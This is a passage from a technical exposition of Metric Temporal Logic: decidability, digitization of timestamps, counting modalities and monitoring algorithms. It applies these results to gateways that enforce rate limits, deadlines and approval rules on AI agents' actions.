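so that each message leaves the queue exactly one unit after it enters.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | write(a) |
| 0.5 | write(b) |
| 1.2 | read(a) |
| 1.5 | read(b) |

At time 0.9 the queue holds a and b, the messages read between 0.9 and 1.9. Messages leave in the order they entered. Because time is dense, any number of messages fits into one time unit, so the queue can grow without limit. Further subformulas require each step to follow the machine's program and the run to end in a halting state.

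If the queue worked perfectly, some trace would satisfy the combined formula if and only if the machine halts. No algorithm can decide halting for every machine, so none could decide satisfiability. The construction fails when time is measured in whole ticks, because three write(a) events at tick 4 need only one read(a) at tick 5, so the trace no longer records how many messages the queue holds.

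In pointwise semantics, even over dense time, the construction allows an extra read(c) at time 1.7 without a write(c) at 0.7. In continuous semantics, the formula G (write(c) ↔ F_=1 read(c)) excludes this, because at 0.7 a read of c is exactly one unit ahead but there is no write. In pointwise semantics, the formula is not evaluated at 0.7 because no event occurs then. It therefore describes a faulty machine, whose queue can gain messages that were never written. A past operator can exclude the extra read, because G (read(c) → P_=1 write(c)) requires a write exactly one unit before each read. MTL with past operators is therefore undecidable in pointwise semantics too.

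For more than a decade, researchers overlooked this gap and wrote in published papers that any logic that can express "exactly one unit later" is undecidable. Ouaknine and Worrell showed that this is false for finite traces in pointwise semantics.

### Why finite traces are easier than infinite ones

Their algorithm searches for a trace event by event. At each point the formula leaves a list of obligations with ages, such as "a stop is due for an alarm that is 3.2 minutes old". Only the whole-number part of each age and the order of the fractional parts matter, up to the largest constant in the formula. If a continuation can meet a list of obligations, it can also meet any list contained in it. The search can therefore abandon a path once its current list contains an earlier one. Higman's lemma guarantees that this happens on every infinite path, so every path is eventually cut off and the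 search ends.

However, the worst-case running time is *non-primitive-recursive*, so it eventually outgrows 2ⁿ, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and every longer tower of exponentials of fixed height. To prove this, Ouaknine and Worrell read the faulty machine's run backwards, so that messages that appear from nowhere become messages that vanish. Philippe Schnoebelen had already proved that analysing queues that lose messages can take this long.

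Over infinite traces, a formula can also require something to happen infinitely often. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On Metric Temporal Logic and Faulty Turing Machines*, used this to work around the queue's faults and prove full MTL undecidable. They start with a Turing machine T that uses more and more tape if it never halts. A queue machine simulates T on n blank cells until T runs out of cells. It then blanks the cells, removes one and restarts T, repeating this until no cells remain. It then visits a marked state and starts the next cycle with n + 1 blank cells.

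Errors in the queue can add cells but never remove them, so each simulation lowers the number of cells by at most one, and by exactly one only if no error occurred. Now suppose T halts after using N cells, but the queue machine still visits the marked state infinitely often. Eventually a cycle starts with at least N cells. The number of cells has to reach zero in steps of at most one, so some simulation lowers it from N to N − 1. That simulation had enough cells and no errors, so T must have halted in it. But the queue machine stops when T halts, a contradiction. If T instead runs forever, an error-free run visits the marked state infinitely often. An algorithm for satisfiability would therefore decide whether T halts.

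This proof depends on behaviour that never ends. Any violation of a rule with a deadline shows up in a finite prefix, and the first of the two papers uses this to show that model checking remains decidable for *Safety MTL*, in which every "until" has a bounded interval once negations have been moved inwards to the events. The rule that a stop follows every alarm within five minutes is in Safety MTL. Ho and colleagues note that satisfiability and model checking of full MTL need only exponential space over a bounded stretch of dense time. Whether an owner's rules are consistent over the next year is therefore decidable.

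### Giving up exact distances

In *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, Alur, Feder and Henzinger kept dense time, continuous semantics and infinite traces, but restricted the formulas to MITL, which has no single-point intervals. An author who wants a reply after exactly five units must therefore approximate, for example with "between 4.9 and 5.1". She can choose any finite precision, because multiplying all the constants by a common denominator turns them into whole numbers.

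MITL forbids exact time constraints such as F_=5. Under G (p → F_=5 q), every p needs its own q exactly 5 time units later, but under G (p → F_[5,6] q), a single q at time 6 is enough for every p between times 0 and 1, however many there are. An automaton for an MITL formula therefore doesn't have to keep a separate clock for each p. Alur and colleagues translate every MITL formula into a timed automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, and then test whether the automaton accepts any trace.

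That test must handle infinitely many clock values. But two situations lead to the same possible futures if the automaton is in the same state, the clocks have the same whole-number parts, and their fractional parts come in the same order and are zero for the same clocks. A clock's exact value no longer matters once it passes the largest constant it is compared with. This leaves finitely many cases to search. The whole procedure takes *exponential space*, meaning that its memory use grows at most exponentially with the length of the formula. If every interval has the form "at most b" or "at least a", polynomial space is enough.

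MITL can still express some exact times. For example, it can express "the next stop after an alarm comes exactly five minutes later" as the conjunction of "no stop occurs before five minutes" and "a stop occurs within five minutes". It can't express an exact time distance to a later event if other events of the same kind may occur in between.

Earlier work had made the clock less precise instead. If a digital clock records only ticks, "exactly 5" means five ticks. Alur and colleagues point out that the real time between two events can then be as little as 4.1 or as much as 5.9 units. With this reading, full MTL is decidable in exponential space.

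| Formulas | Timestamps | Evaluated at | Traces | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL | whole | events | infinite | decidable in exponential space |
| MITL | real | every instant | infinite | decidable in exponential space |
| MTL | real | events | finite | decidable at non-primitive-recursive cost |
| MTL | real | events | infinite | undecidable |
| MTL | real | every instant | infinite | undecidable |
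| MTL with past operators | real | events | finite or infinite | undecidable |

The last row looks discouraging for the approval rules, which use past operators. An author can often rewrite them, though. For a single release, "every deployment follows an approval that is at least a day old" is equivalent to

(G ¬deploy) ∨ ((¬deploy) U (approve ∧ G_<1440 ¬deploy))

Either the agent never deploys the release, or it deploys nothing until some approval and for another day after that. The new formula refers only to the present and future and uses only a "less than" bound, so it is in the part of MITL that takes less computation to check.

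### Checking one recorded trace

These results don't make it hard to check a log. Satisfiability requires a search through infinitely many traces, and model checking has to cover every behaviour of the model, but a monitor checks only one trace. It can compute the truth value of each subformula at each event, starting with the smallest. Each temporal operator needs at most one pass over the trace per event, so a formula with five temporal operators takes at most 5 × 28 × 28 = 3,920 steps on the company's 28-event trace.

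This is also true of the formulas that encode a Turing machine. A program can easily check whether a given trace records a correct halting run, but no algorithm can find such a trace in general. A gateway can therefore enforce MTL rules even though MTL is undecidable, but undecidability does limit what an owner can establish about those rules in advance. How much memory a monitor needs while events arrive is a separate question.

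### When whole ticks give the right answer

Real clocks measure time in discrete steps, so the timestamps in a log are rounded, and simple rounding can hide a breach. Suppose an agent's payments must be at least 3,600 seconds apart, and it pays at 0.9 seconds and again at 3,600.1 seconds. The payments are 3,599.2 seconds apart, which breaks the rule, but rounding down gives timestamps of 0 and 3,600, which satisfy it. Rounding to the nearest second gives 1 and 3,600, which reveals the breach. However, it hides the breach if the payments are at 0.4 and 3,599.6 seconds, which are also 3,599.2 seconds apart but round to 0 and 3,600.

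*Digitization* solves this by rounding the same trace in several ways. For each threshold between 0 and 1, it rounds down every timestamp whose fractional part is below the threshold and rounds up the rest. Each threshold gives a whole-tick version of the trace, and the trace passes only if all the versions satisfy the rule. A threshold of 0.5 catches the first pair of payments, and the second pair is caught by a threshold of 0.7, which rounds both timestamps down, to 0 and 3,599. The method is exact for this rule because some threshold puts two payments at most 3,599 ticks apart if and only if they are less than 3,600 seconds apart.

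*What good are digital clocks?* (Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli, 1992) gives two conditions under which checking a system at whole-number times is enough to establish a property in continuous time. The system must be closed under digitization, which means that every whole-tick version of one of its behaviours is also one of its behaviours. The property must be closed under inverse digitization, which means that a behaviour has the property whenever all its whole-tick versions do. If both conditions hold and a real-valued behaviour violates the property, then one of its whole-tick versions also violates it. That version is also a possible behaviour of the system, so a search restricted to whole ticks will find it.

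Henzinger and colleagues showed that whole-tick checks suffice for all systems that can be modelled as timed transition systems, in which each step has a minimum and a maximum delay. Their result covers properties including time-bounded response, such as a stop within five minutes, and time-bounded invariance, such as no payment for an hour. Ouaknine's *Digitisation and Full Abstraction for Dense-Time Model Checking* extended the second condition to a richer model of behaviour, so exact checks can cover liveness as well as safety.

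Strict bounds can violate the first condition. If a model contains a step that takes strictly less than 5 seconds, a delay of 4.9 seconds may round to 5 ticks, which the model forbids. Exact distances can violate the second condition. A trace with an alarm at 0.2 seconds and stops at 1.1 and 1.5 breaks the rule "a stop comes exactly one second after the alarm", because neither stop comes at 1.2. But for every rounding threshold, one of the stops lands exactly one tick after the alarm, so the rounded trace satisfies the rule. Some failures of this kind are unavoidable. Satisfiability of MTL is decidable with whole ticks but undecidable over infinite traces in dense time, so no computable translation can reduce every dense-time question to a whole-tick one.

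### A conservative correction

Digitization needs the original times. A gateway whose log contains only rounded ones can tighten its rules instead. When timestamps are rounded down, the true distance between two events differs from the recorded one by less than a tick in either direction. The one-payment rule then has three cases:

- A recorded distance of 3,599 or less means that the agent has certainly broken the rule.
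- A recorded distance of 3,601 or more means that it has certainly complied.
- A recorded distance of exactly 3,600 leaves the matter open, as with the payments at 0.9 and 3,600.1 seconds.

A gateway that must block every breach should therefore require 3,601 ticks, which makes the agent wait at most one second longer than necessary. Similarly, to allow at most k payments in any period of W ticks, the gateway should require each payment to come at least W + 1 recorded ticks after the k-th payment before it. For a deadline, one tick is subtracted instead, so a stop is certain to come within five ticks only if the recorded distance is at most four.

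An error of one second in an hour hardly matters for payments, and it doesn't build up over a series of them, because the gateway rounds the timestamps and not the gaps between them. The error becomes serious when ticks are coarse. Suppose a log records only dates, a manager approves a release at 23:59 on Monday, and the agent deploys it at 00:01 on Tuesday. The recorded distance is one day, so P_≥1 approve is true two minutes after the approval. Requiring a distance of two days would guarantee a wait of at least 24 hours, but the agent might have to wait up to 48, so a finer clock is the better remedy.

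### Ties and disagreeing clocks

Rounding also creates ties. For example, payments at 3.2 and 3.7 seconds both get timestamp 3. Amara and colleagues allow events to share a timestamp. Ho and colleagues require timestamps to increase strictly, but add that their results also hold with ties, with minor changes. Ouaknine and Worrell allow ties in their undecidability paper, and note that their results hold unchanged if timestamps must increase strictly.

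For rules about agents, the treatment of simultaneous events matters more. In pointwise semantics, these events keep their order in the log. If a manager's revocation and the agent's deployment have the same timestamp, the rule "not revoked since approval" allows the deployment only if the log lists the deployment first. The gateway should therefore log events in the order it handles them. In continuous semantics, each instant has a single state, in which "pay" is either true or false. Two payments at the same instant count as one, so an agent that sends payments in parallel could exceed a rate limit undetected. To prevent this, the log needs a distinct proposition or number for each payment.

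Clock differences add another error when several machines keep the log. If each clock is within half a second of the true time, the measured time between two events stamped by different clocks can be off by up to one second, in addition to any rounding. Allowing for this error means adding one second to a minimum delay and subtracting one second from a deadline. If one gateway stamps both events, a constant error in its clock cancels out.

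Missing events are harder to judge. *Monitoring Time Intervals* explains that in a distributed system, a monitor can't establish without some delay that it has seen every event in an interval. The paper derives this delay from the network delay, the difference between clocks and the rates at which they run. Say an alarm goes off at second 0, a stop is due by second 300, messages take up to two seconds to arrive, and every clock is within half a second of the true time. A stop stamped 300 by another machine may happen as late as 300.5. It can then arrive at 302.5, when the monitor's own clock may read 303. If the monitor declares a breach before then, it may be wrong. In *Monitoring Timed Properties (Revisited)*, Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues build timing uncertainty into the monitor. Their algorithms for MITL track sets of possible clock values instead of single numbers.

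### The case for each time model

Alur and colleagues say that dense time is the most natural way to model real-time systems and that it is compositional, so models of separate parts fit together. Modelers don't have to choose a tick that suits every part, or limit in advance how many events can happen between two others. Ouaknine and Worrell add that whole-number timestamps correspond less closely to physical reality. For some systems, an observer can diagnose every fault with a perfect clock but not with a ticking one, however short the ticks are.

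Supporters of discrete time defend it on computational grounds. *A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics* (2018) says digitization is still used because it makes verification simpler and more scalable. Any log also has a smallest unit of time, and some rules for AI agents use a discrete clock that counts the agent's steps. The discrete model seems sufficient for a gateway that checks deadlines and rate limits, as long as the ticks are short and the limits include the correction for rounding.

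The choice between events and instants affects the monitor more directly. A point-based monitor runs only when the trace has an event, and it considers only the times of recorded events. An interval-based monitor has to work out when each subformula is true, including between events. Researchers have developed both kinds of monitoring algorithm for formulas with only past operators, and compared them on formulas for which the two semantics agree. The point-based algorithms were conceptually simpler and more efficient.

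An agent's tool calls are events, so a gateway loses little by using the simpler kind. It can also handle lasting conditions if the log records when they begin and end. For example, "the account is frozen" can then be written as (¬unfreeze) S freeze.

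## Proofs about counting events in a window

The 60-case formula for "at most two payments in any hour" relies on whole-minute timestamps. In continuous semantics, whether another formula can replace it depends on the time unit. Hunter (2012), in *The expressiveness of MTL with counting*, notes that MTL with whole-number bounds cannot express that something happens n times within the next time unit. An hourly limit of two payments therefore can't be written when the unit is an hour, but it can when the unit is a minute.

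The missing operators are the *counting modalities*. C_n φ is true at time t if φ is true at n or more instants strictly between t and t + 1. From here on, the time unit is one hour, except where a formula uses minutes. A limit of 20 payments an hour then means that C_21 pay is never true. C_n counts events in the hour after t, whereas a gateway counts events in the hour before, but the direction makes no difference for a limit that applies to every one-hour window.

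### Two payments in the next hour

Suppose an agent makes a payment every 40 minutes, starting at minute 0 and never stopping. At minute 10, the next hour contains one payment, at minute 40. At minute 30, the next hour contains two, at minutes 40 and 80. C_2 pay therefore becomes true 20 minutes after each payment, when no payment occurs.

In *Expressiveness of Metric Modalities for Continuous Time* (2007), Hirshfeld and Rabinovich used this trace to prove that MITL cannot express C_2. They showed that from some point on, every MITL formula about payments is always true, always false, true exactly at the payments or true exactly between them. The formula "pay" is true exactly at the payments, and combining formulas that follow these four patterns with "not", "and" or "if, then" gives one of the same four. Every hour contains both payments and gaps, so F_<1 φ is always true unless φ is always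 false, in which case F_<1 φ is always false too. Similar checks cover the other operators. But C_2 pay is true in only half of each gap, which matches none of the four patterns.

The result confirms Pnueli's conjecture that MITL cannot express "X and then Y both happen within the next unit". The *Pnueli modalities* extend this property to n events. P_n(X₁, …, Xₙ) is true if X₁ to Xₙ happen in that order within the next unit, for example if an agent opens an account, moves money into it and closes it within an hour. C_n is the special case in which all the Xs are the same. Hirshfeld and Rabinovich also proved that MITL cannot express C_n even with the Pnueli modalities for up to n − 1 events added. MITL with the modalities for up to 20 events therefore cannot express a limit of 20 payments, which requires C_21.

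The 40-minute example fails for full MTL, which also has exact distances. F_=1 pay is true exactly 20 minutes after each payment, which is when C_2 pay changes. For full MTL, we can instead compare two traces that Hirshfeld and Rabinovich use to prove a stronger theorem. One has a payment every 30 minutes and the other has one every 20 minutes, and neither has a beginning or an end. Shifting either trace by an hour leaves it unchanged, so F_=1 φ is true exactly when φ is. Every MTL formula in whole hours therefore follows the same one of the four patterns in both traces.

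The rule "never three payments in less than an hour" allows payments every 30 minutes, since three of them span a full hour, but forbids payments every 20 minutes, since three of them span only 40 minutes. No MTL formula in whole hours can distinguish these two schedules, so none can express the rule. Comparing payments every three minutes with payments every two minutes shows in the same way that no such formula can express a limit of 20. The argument does not apply to the one-payment cool-down, because F_<1 pay distinguishes hourly payments from half-hourly ones.

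### Why a few more operators are not enough

The designer of a policy language might try to add a few powerful operators from which policy authors could build every count. Two operators are enough if the language deals only with the order of events and doesn't measure time. Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that "until" and "since" can express everything about an instant that can be expressed in *first-order logic*, which builds statements from "before", "for every instant" and "there is an instant". For example, nesting F twenty times expresses that 20 payments lie ahead.

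For measured windows, however, Hirshfeld and Rabinovich proved that a family of operators cannot express every C_n if all its definitions are below some fixed *quantifier depth*, which is the number of "for every" and "there is" phrases nested inside one another. The obvious definition of C_n has depth n, since it asserts that there is a first payment, a second one and so on. The theorem holds even if the family is infinite and its definitions can refer to sets of instants and to "exactly one unit later".

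The proof uses traces M_k with k evenly spaced payments an hour, again without beginning or end. Sliding such a trace by one gap, or stretching and squeezing all its gaps in the same way, preserves the order of instants and which pairs are exactly an hour apart. A formula about one instant can therefore follow only one of the four patterns.

Fix a maximum depth for the operators' definitions. Up to equivalence, only finitely many relevant definitions are within that depth, say r of them. Each has one of four patterns in each trace, so a trace can have at most 4^r combinations. There are infinitely many traces, so two of them, M_k and M_l with k < l, must have the same combination. No formula built from these operators can distinguish the two traces, however deeply the operators are nested. But C_k pay is false at the payments in M_k, where only k − 1 more payments fall strictly within the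 next hour, and true everywhere in M_l.

This proof needs a time line without a first moment. Hirshfeld and Rabinovich conjectured that the theorem also holds for time that starts at 0, but found the proof too cumbersome to finish. Their results about MITL and the Pnueli modalities hold for both kinds of time line.

### Adding counting, or finer bounds

Hunter (2012), in *When is Metric Temporal Logic Expressively Complete?*, proved that in continuous semantics, MTL with whole-number time bounds, every C_n and its backward-looking counterpart can express exactly what first-order logic with order and "+1" can. Here t + 1 is the instant one unit after t. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because the counting modalities have no common maximum depth.

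Finer bounds work too. Two payments within the next 60 minutes must satisfy at least one of these formulas, in which the bounds are minutes:

- F_(0,30) (pay ∧ F_(0,30) pay)
- F_(30,60) (pay ∧ P_(0,30) pay)
- F_(0,30) pay ∧ F_(30,60) pay

The formulas cover two payments in the first half-hour, two in the last half-hour, and one in each. Nesting is safe because the inner window stays within the hour. A payment less than 30 minutes after one in the first half-hour comes before minute 60, and a payment less than 30 minutes before one in the last half-hour comes after minute 0. If one of the payments comes at exactly minute 30, one of the first two formulas covers the pair.

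Hunter, Ouaknine and Worrell (2012) proved in *Expressive Completeness for Metric Temporal Logic* that MTL with all rational numbers as bounds is as expressive as first-order logic with a function "+q" for each rational q. Hunter then showed that, for any set of bounds closed under addition and subtraction, MTL is as expressive as first-order logic with the same constants exactly when another permitted bound lies between any two. Sums and differences of 1 and √2 meet this condition, and could describe a system with two clocks that start together but run at unrelated speeds.

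Higher counts need finer bounds. To find three payments in an hour, the method divides the hour into six pieces of ten minutes. If all three payments fall in one piece, the method finds them with nested windows that extend forwards from the first half-hour and backwards from the second. Otherwise a boundary separates one payment from the other two, and the method finds those two by halving the part that contains them. All these bounds are whole minutes, so MTL can express an hourly limit of two payments if the bounds need not be whole hours, though the formula is long.

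### When the log has a maximum length

Ho and colleagues proved that counting adds no expressive power to MTL in pointwise semantics if the duration of a trace has a fixed limit. Their method uses past operators to find the first event, which is the only one without an earlier event. A formula can then identify the hour, counted from the start of the trace, in which any event falls.

Suppose the current event is in hour 5. The next 60 minutes cover the rest of hour 5 and the beginning of hour 6. Later payments in hour 5 are less than an hour away, so the formula only has to count them in order. For payments in hour 6, it must also check that the last one it counts is less than an hour away, which ensures that the earlier ones are too. The formula lists every way of dividing the n payments between the two hours and repeats this list for every hour of the trace.

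This is why the trace needs a maximum duration. Without one, the list of hours would never end. Even with one, the formula can be very long. For 21 payments in a 30-day log, there are 22 ways to divide the payments and 720 possible hours, which makes 15,840 cases. Every real log has a maximum length, so the impossibility theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but a formula this long is impractical to write or review.

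Even with counting, MTL in pointwise semantics is still less expressive than first-order logic. Ho and colleagues give an example that amounts to "for some payment, the first event between one and two hours later is also a payment". A formula can express this in continuous semantics by referring to the instant exactly one hour later and then to the next event, but not in pointwise semantics, because there may be no event at that instant. They add generalised versions of "until" and "since" to close this gap.

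### What counting costs

Hirshfeld and Rabinovich note that the decidable temporal logics in the literature all remain decidable with counting modalities added. Madnani, Krishna and Pandya (2015), in *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting*, studied finite traces of any length in pointwise semantics, with only future operators. In this setting too, MTL cannot express that exactly two events of a given kind happen in the next time unit.

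They also consider an "until" operator that counts events along the way. It can express that after an alarm the agent stops within five minutes and makes at most three payments before stopping. A count over a fixed window can't replace this operator, because the counting period ends when the agent stops. In their setting, neither operator can express everything the other can.

To prove that MTL with both operators is decidable, Madnani and colleagues translate it back into plain MTL by adding labels to the trace. In a simplified version of their idea, the gateway numbers payments from 1 to 20 and then starts again at 1. Let pay_i be a payment with number i. With bounds in minutes, the limit of 20 payments an hour becomes twenty cool-down rules, one for each i:

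G (pay_i → ¬P′_<60 pay_i)

Among any 21 successive payments, the first and last have the same number, so 21 payments in less than an hour violate one of the rules. Conversely, two payments with the same number have at least 19 others between them, so they can be less than an hour apart only if the trace exceeds the limit. The rules are therefore exact, even in dense time. They don't contradict the impossibility theorem because the numbers are extra information that the original trace lacks. The new formula is *equisatisfiable* with the old one, meaning that a trace satisfies the limit if and only if its payments can be numbered so that it satisfies the new rules. A gateway that writes its own log can number payments the same way, as long as the agent can't choose the numbers.

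The translation preserves decidability, including for MITL, because it introduces no new exact distances. It can make a formula exponentially longer, though, so Madnani and colleagues could only show that MITL with counting needs at most doubly exponential space. This bound is *elementary*, meaning that it is at most a tower of exponentials of fixed height, and full MTL has no such bound. Ho and Madnani (2024), in *When Do You Start Counting?*, cite earlier work showing that MITL still needs only exponential space when the counting or Pnueli modalities are added for windows that begin or end at the present.

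*MightyPPL* (Ho, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) presents a model checker that handles Pnueli modalities, past operators and some exact distances, such as G (p → F_=5 q). In the paper's benchmarks, it performed significantly better than TEMPORA, a tool by Akshay and colleagues. An owner could use such a tool to find conflicts between a rate limit and a deadline. For example, if the agent must pay every invoice within ten minutes but can make only 20 payments an hour, it cannot obey both rules when 21 invoices arrive together.

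### Windows that start later

Some rules count events in a window that starts later, such as "at least two payments between one and two hours from now". A logic with exact distances can express this as F_=1 C_2 pay in continuous semantics. MITL has no exact distances, and Ho and Madnani found that a published formula meant to do without them was wrong. In effect, it required that from every instant in the next hour, an hour-long window with two payments begins less than an hour later.

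Their counterexample, converted to minutes, has payments at minutes 48, 54, 102 and 126 and other events at minutes 0, 36, 42 and 96. Only the payment at minute 102 falls between minutes 60 and 120, so the rule is false at minute 0, but the proposed formula is true in pointwise semantics. From the events at minutes 36 and 42, the formula reaches windows that begin at minutes 42 and 48 and contain two payments each. From the events at minutes 48 and 54, it reaches another two-payment window that begins at minute 96. None of these windows has both its payments between minutes 60 and 120.

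Ho and Madnani repaired the idea with a more complicated formula that excludes such near misses. In continuous semantics, counting from the present is therefore as powerful as counting in any later window that isn't a single point. In pointwise semantics, their construction also needs the trace to have events at certain instants, where a modeller can add dummy events.

### The discrete case and its size

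In discrete time, MTL can express any limit on the number of events in a bounded window, because a formula can list the forbidden combinations. For the limit "at most 2 events in any 5 ticks", with at most one event per tick, a violation is an event followed by two more within the next four ticks. Their distances from the first event can be 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, or 3 and 4. The formula forbids these six patterns, such as p ∧ F_=1 p ∧ F_=3 p.

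For a limit of k events in W ticks, there are as many patterns as ways to choose k of the W − 1 ticks after the first event. For 20 events in an hour of one-second ticks (W = 3,600), that is about 5 × 10⁵² patterns. Intervals can merge some of them, as in the 60-case formula for two payments an hour.

The list of patterns is shorter in a language that allows subformulas to be named and reused. Let A(j, d) mean "at least j events in the next d ticks". It is true if A(j, d − 1) is true at the next tick, or if the next tick has an event and A(j − 1, d − 1) is true at that tick. The table compares this method with the list of patterns and with numbered events.

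| Limit | Forbidden patterns | Named subformulas, at most | Rules for numbered events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 5 ticks | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 in 60 ticks | 1,711 | 118 | 2 |
| 20 in 60 ticks | about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1,180 | 20 |
| 20 in 3,600 ticks | about 5.2 × 10⁵² | 71,980 | 20 |

Madnani and colleagues cite a matching result for temporal logic without measured time, where a counting "until" adds no expressive power but makes some formulas exponentially shorter. Shorter formulas are a good enough reason for a policy language to have a count operator, such as the CNT of Basin and colleagues. With it, a policy writer can raise a limit from 20 to 200 by changing one number, and a reviewer can easily see the limit.

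The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to programs. A sliding-window limiter can enforce an hourly limit that no MTL formula with whole-hour time bounds expresses, because the limiter can keep a running total and an MTL formula has no variable to store one.

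## The cost of monitoring, in proofs and benchmarks

Some short MTL formulas state rules that no program can check while events are still arriving, although programs can enforce some limits that no MTL formula expresses.

### Rules that a monitor can decide

Amara and colleagues call a formula *violation-monitorable* if some monitor reports every violation after finitely many events and never reports a false one. A formula is *satisfaction-monitorable* if a monitor can do the same for satisfaction. A formula's author can often tell which kind it is by reading it. She first rewrites it so that "until" is the only temporal operator, then ignores every "until" that has a bounded interval or only refers to the next event. She then counts the negations around each remaining "until". However deeply the operators are nested, the formula is violation-monitorable if all the counts are odd and satisfaction-monitorable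 if all are even. If no "until" remains, it is both.

The table applies the test to four rules, with times in minutes. F′ is "eventually" without the current event.

| Rule | Rewritten formula | What a monitor can detect |
|---|---|---|
| G (pay → ¬F′_<60 pay) | ¬(true U (pay ∧ F′_<60 pay)) | every violation |
| G (alarm → F_≤5 stop) | ¬(true U (alarm ∧ ¬(true U_≤5 stop))) | every violation |
| F deploy | true U deploy | every satisfaction |
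| G (request → F grant) | ¬(true U (request ∧ ¬(true U grant))) | neither |

The cool-down and the deadline each have one unbounded "until", inside one negation. A limit of 20 payments an hour behaves like the cool-down. In the last rule, the outer "until" is inside one negation and the inner one is inside two, so the rule fails the test. Failing the test doesn't prove that a formula is unmonitorable, but this formula is unmonitorable because a late grant can always arrive.

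A monitor can never confirm that an agent will always obey a rate limit, since the next payment might break it. An owner who wants the monitor to confirm success has to give the rule a time limit. With G_≤43200 in place of G, the cool-down rule applies for 30 days and every interval is bounded, so the monitor can report success when the 30 days are over.

Some rules fall in between. Suppose a test must follow every deployment after two to five minutes, and another deployment must come at some point after the test:

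G (deploy → F_[2,5] (test ∧ F deploy))

Any monitor can report a missing test as a violation. But if the test comes on time and the agent never deploys again, no finite part of the trace contains the violation, so Amara and colleagues classify the formula as unmonitorable. Grosen and colleagues used a weaker definition in 2025, under which the formula is monitorable because a verdict always remains possible. The stricter definition is more useful to an owner, who has to know whether a breach could occur without the monitor reporting it.

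Grosen and colleagues also require a verdict as soon as all continuations of the trace agree. No program can do this for full MTL, because before the first event it would have to determine whether every possible trace satisfies the formula, which is undecidable. Amara and colleagues avoid the problem by letting their monitors report later than the earliest possible moment. Data makes early verdicts harder still. Gianola and colleagues, whose monitor for a ticket-buying agent looks ahead to possible continuations, note that the task becomes undecidable even with simple forms of arithmetic, so they restrict their formulas. A gateway enforcing a rate limit loses little by not looking ahead, because when a payment request arrives, it can tell whether the payment would break the limit.

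### Checking a count

A sliding-window limiter for "at most k payments in any hour" only needs to store the times of the last k payments it allowed. It refuses a new request if the oldest of the k is less than an hour old, and otherwise overwrites that time with the new one. Each request takes one comparison, however large k is.

Here is a run with k = 3 and requests at seven different minutes.

| Minute of request | Stored times | Minutes since the oldest of three | Decision |
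|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | allow |
| 20 | 0 | | allow |
| 45 | 0, 20 | | allow |
| 50 | 0, 20, 45 | 50 | refuse |
| 60 | 0, 20, 45 | 60 | allow |
| 70 | 20, 45, 60 | 50 | refuse |
| 85 | 20, 45, 60 | 65 | allow |

A monitor that can only report breaches would report four on the same requests, whereas the gateway refuses two payments. The payment at minute 50 would go through, so the monitor would have to store it. The payment at minute 60 would then be the fourth within an hour, and those at minutes 70 and 85 would each be the fifth.

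### Checking a sum

A cap on the total amount takes more memory. The gateway has to subtract each payment when it leaves the window, so it must store the amount and time of every payment in the window. In their work on aggregations, Basin and colleagues keep a running total for each user, adding each withdrawal when it enters the window and subtracting it when it leaves. This requires two small updates per withdrawal, instead of summing the whole window again at every event.

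Subtraction doesn't work for every quantity. When the largest payment leaves the window, the new maximum can't be computed from the old one. For such cases, MonPoly has an algorithm that combines stored partial results, such as the maxima of shorter stretches. It works for any operation where how the terms are grouped doesn't affect the result, and it uses as few combining steps as possible.

If memory is limited, the gateway can store one subtotal for every five minutes, so an hourly cap requires at most thirteen numbers. The gateway drops a subtotal only when its entire five minutes are outside the window, so each payment counts for between 60 and 65 minutes. The agent may have to wait up to five minutes longer than the rule requires, but it can never exceed the cap.

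### Checking "since" and deadlines

For "φ since ψ, within I", a monitor stores the times at which ψ was true, which serve as anchors. Take the rule that a deployment needs an approval between one and seven days old that nobody has revoked, (¬revoke) S_[1,7] approve with times in days. At each event, the algorithm of Basin and colleagues does the following:

1. It deletes anchors more than seven days old.
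2. If the event is a revocation, it deletes all the others.
3. If the event is an approval, it adds the current time.
4. It reports "true" if some anchor is at least one day old.

With approvals on days 0 and 3, a deployment on day 8 complies because the second approval is five days old. The first is too old to count. If a manager revokes approval on day 9 and approves again on day 9.5, a deployment on day 10 fails because the only anchor is half a day old. The monitor keeps that anchor because it will count from day 10.5.

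If the interval has only one limit, the monitor needs only one anchor. The anchor is the earliest valid approval for "at least a day old" and the latest for "at most a day old".

A deadline works similarly. For "a stop within five minutes of every alarm", one stop answers all the alarms before it, so the monitor stores only the time of the earliest unanswered alarm. Now suppose the stop must come between one and five minutes after the alarm, perhaps because the agent needs a minute to finish its current task. With alarms at minutes 0, 0.5 and 0.9, a stop at 1.6 answers the first two, and the agent has until 5.9 to answer the third. A stop at 1.2 answers only the first, and the agent has until 5.5 to answer the second. The monitor can't predict when the stop will come, so it has to keep all three times. Amara and colleagues note that such rules have no fixed memory limit in general, but deadlines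 whose interval starts at zero do.

Deadlines also delay the verdict. MonPoly postpones the evaluation of a formula at an event until it has read the later events on which the answer depends, which can take up to the formula's horizon. A gateway has to answer a request at once. It can use the same rule if its author turns the formula round to look backwards:

G ¬((¬stop) S′_>5 alarm)

This formula forbids an alarm from being more than five minutes old with no stop between it and the current event. The violation now occurs at the first event after the deadline instead of at the alarm, and the monitor can detect it using only the events so far.

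### Bounds that do not grow with the log

A monitor may run for years, so the first property to look for is *trace-length independence*, meaning that its time and memory requirements don't depend on how many events it has processed. Thati and Rosu (2005) achieved this for whole-number timestamps in *Monitoring Algorithms for Metric Temporal Logic*. After each event, their procedure rewrites the formula into the condition that the rest of the trace must satisfy, so it can discard the events it has read. For example, if a stop is due within 300 seconds and 100 seconds pass without one, F_≤300 stop becomes F_≤200 stop.

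The upper bounds on the resources a monitor needs are exponential in the size of the formula, and doubly exponential if its constants are written in binary. Part of this comes from the history a monitor must store. To check "a payment exactly 3,600 seconds ago" in one-second ticks, it needs one bit for each of the last 3,600 ticks, although 3,600 takes only twelve binary digits to write. Thati and Rosu also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Rules for agents tend to be short, and most need far less than the worst case.

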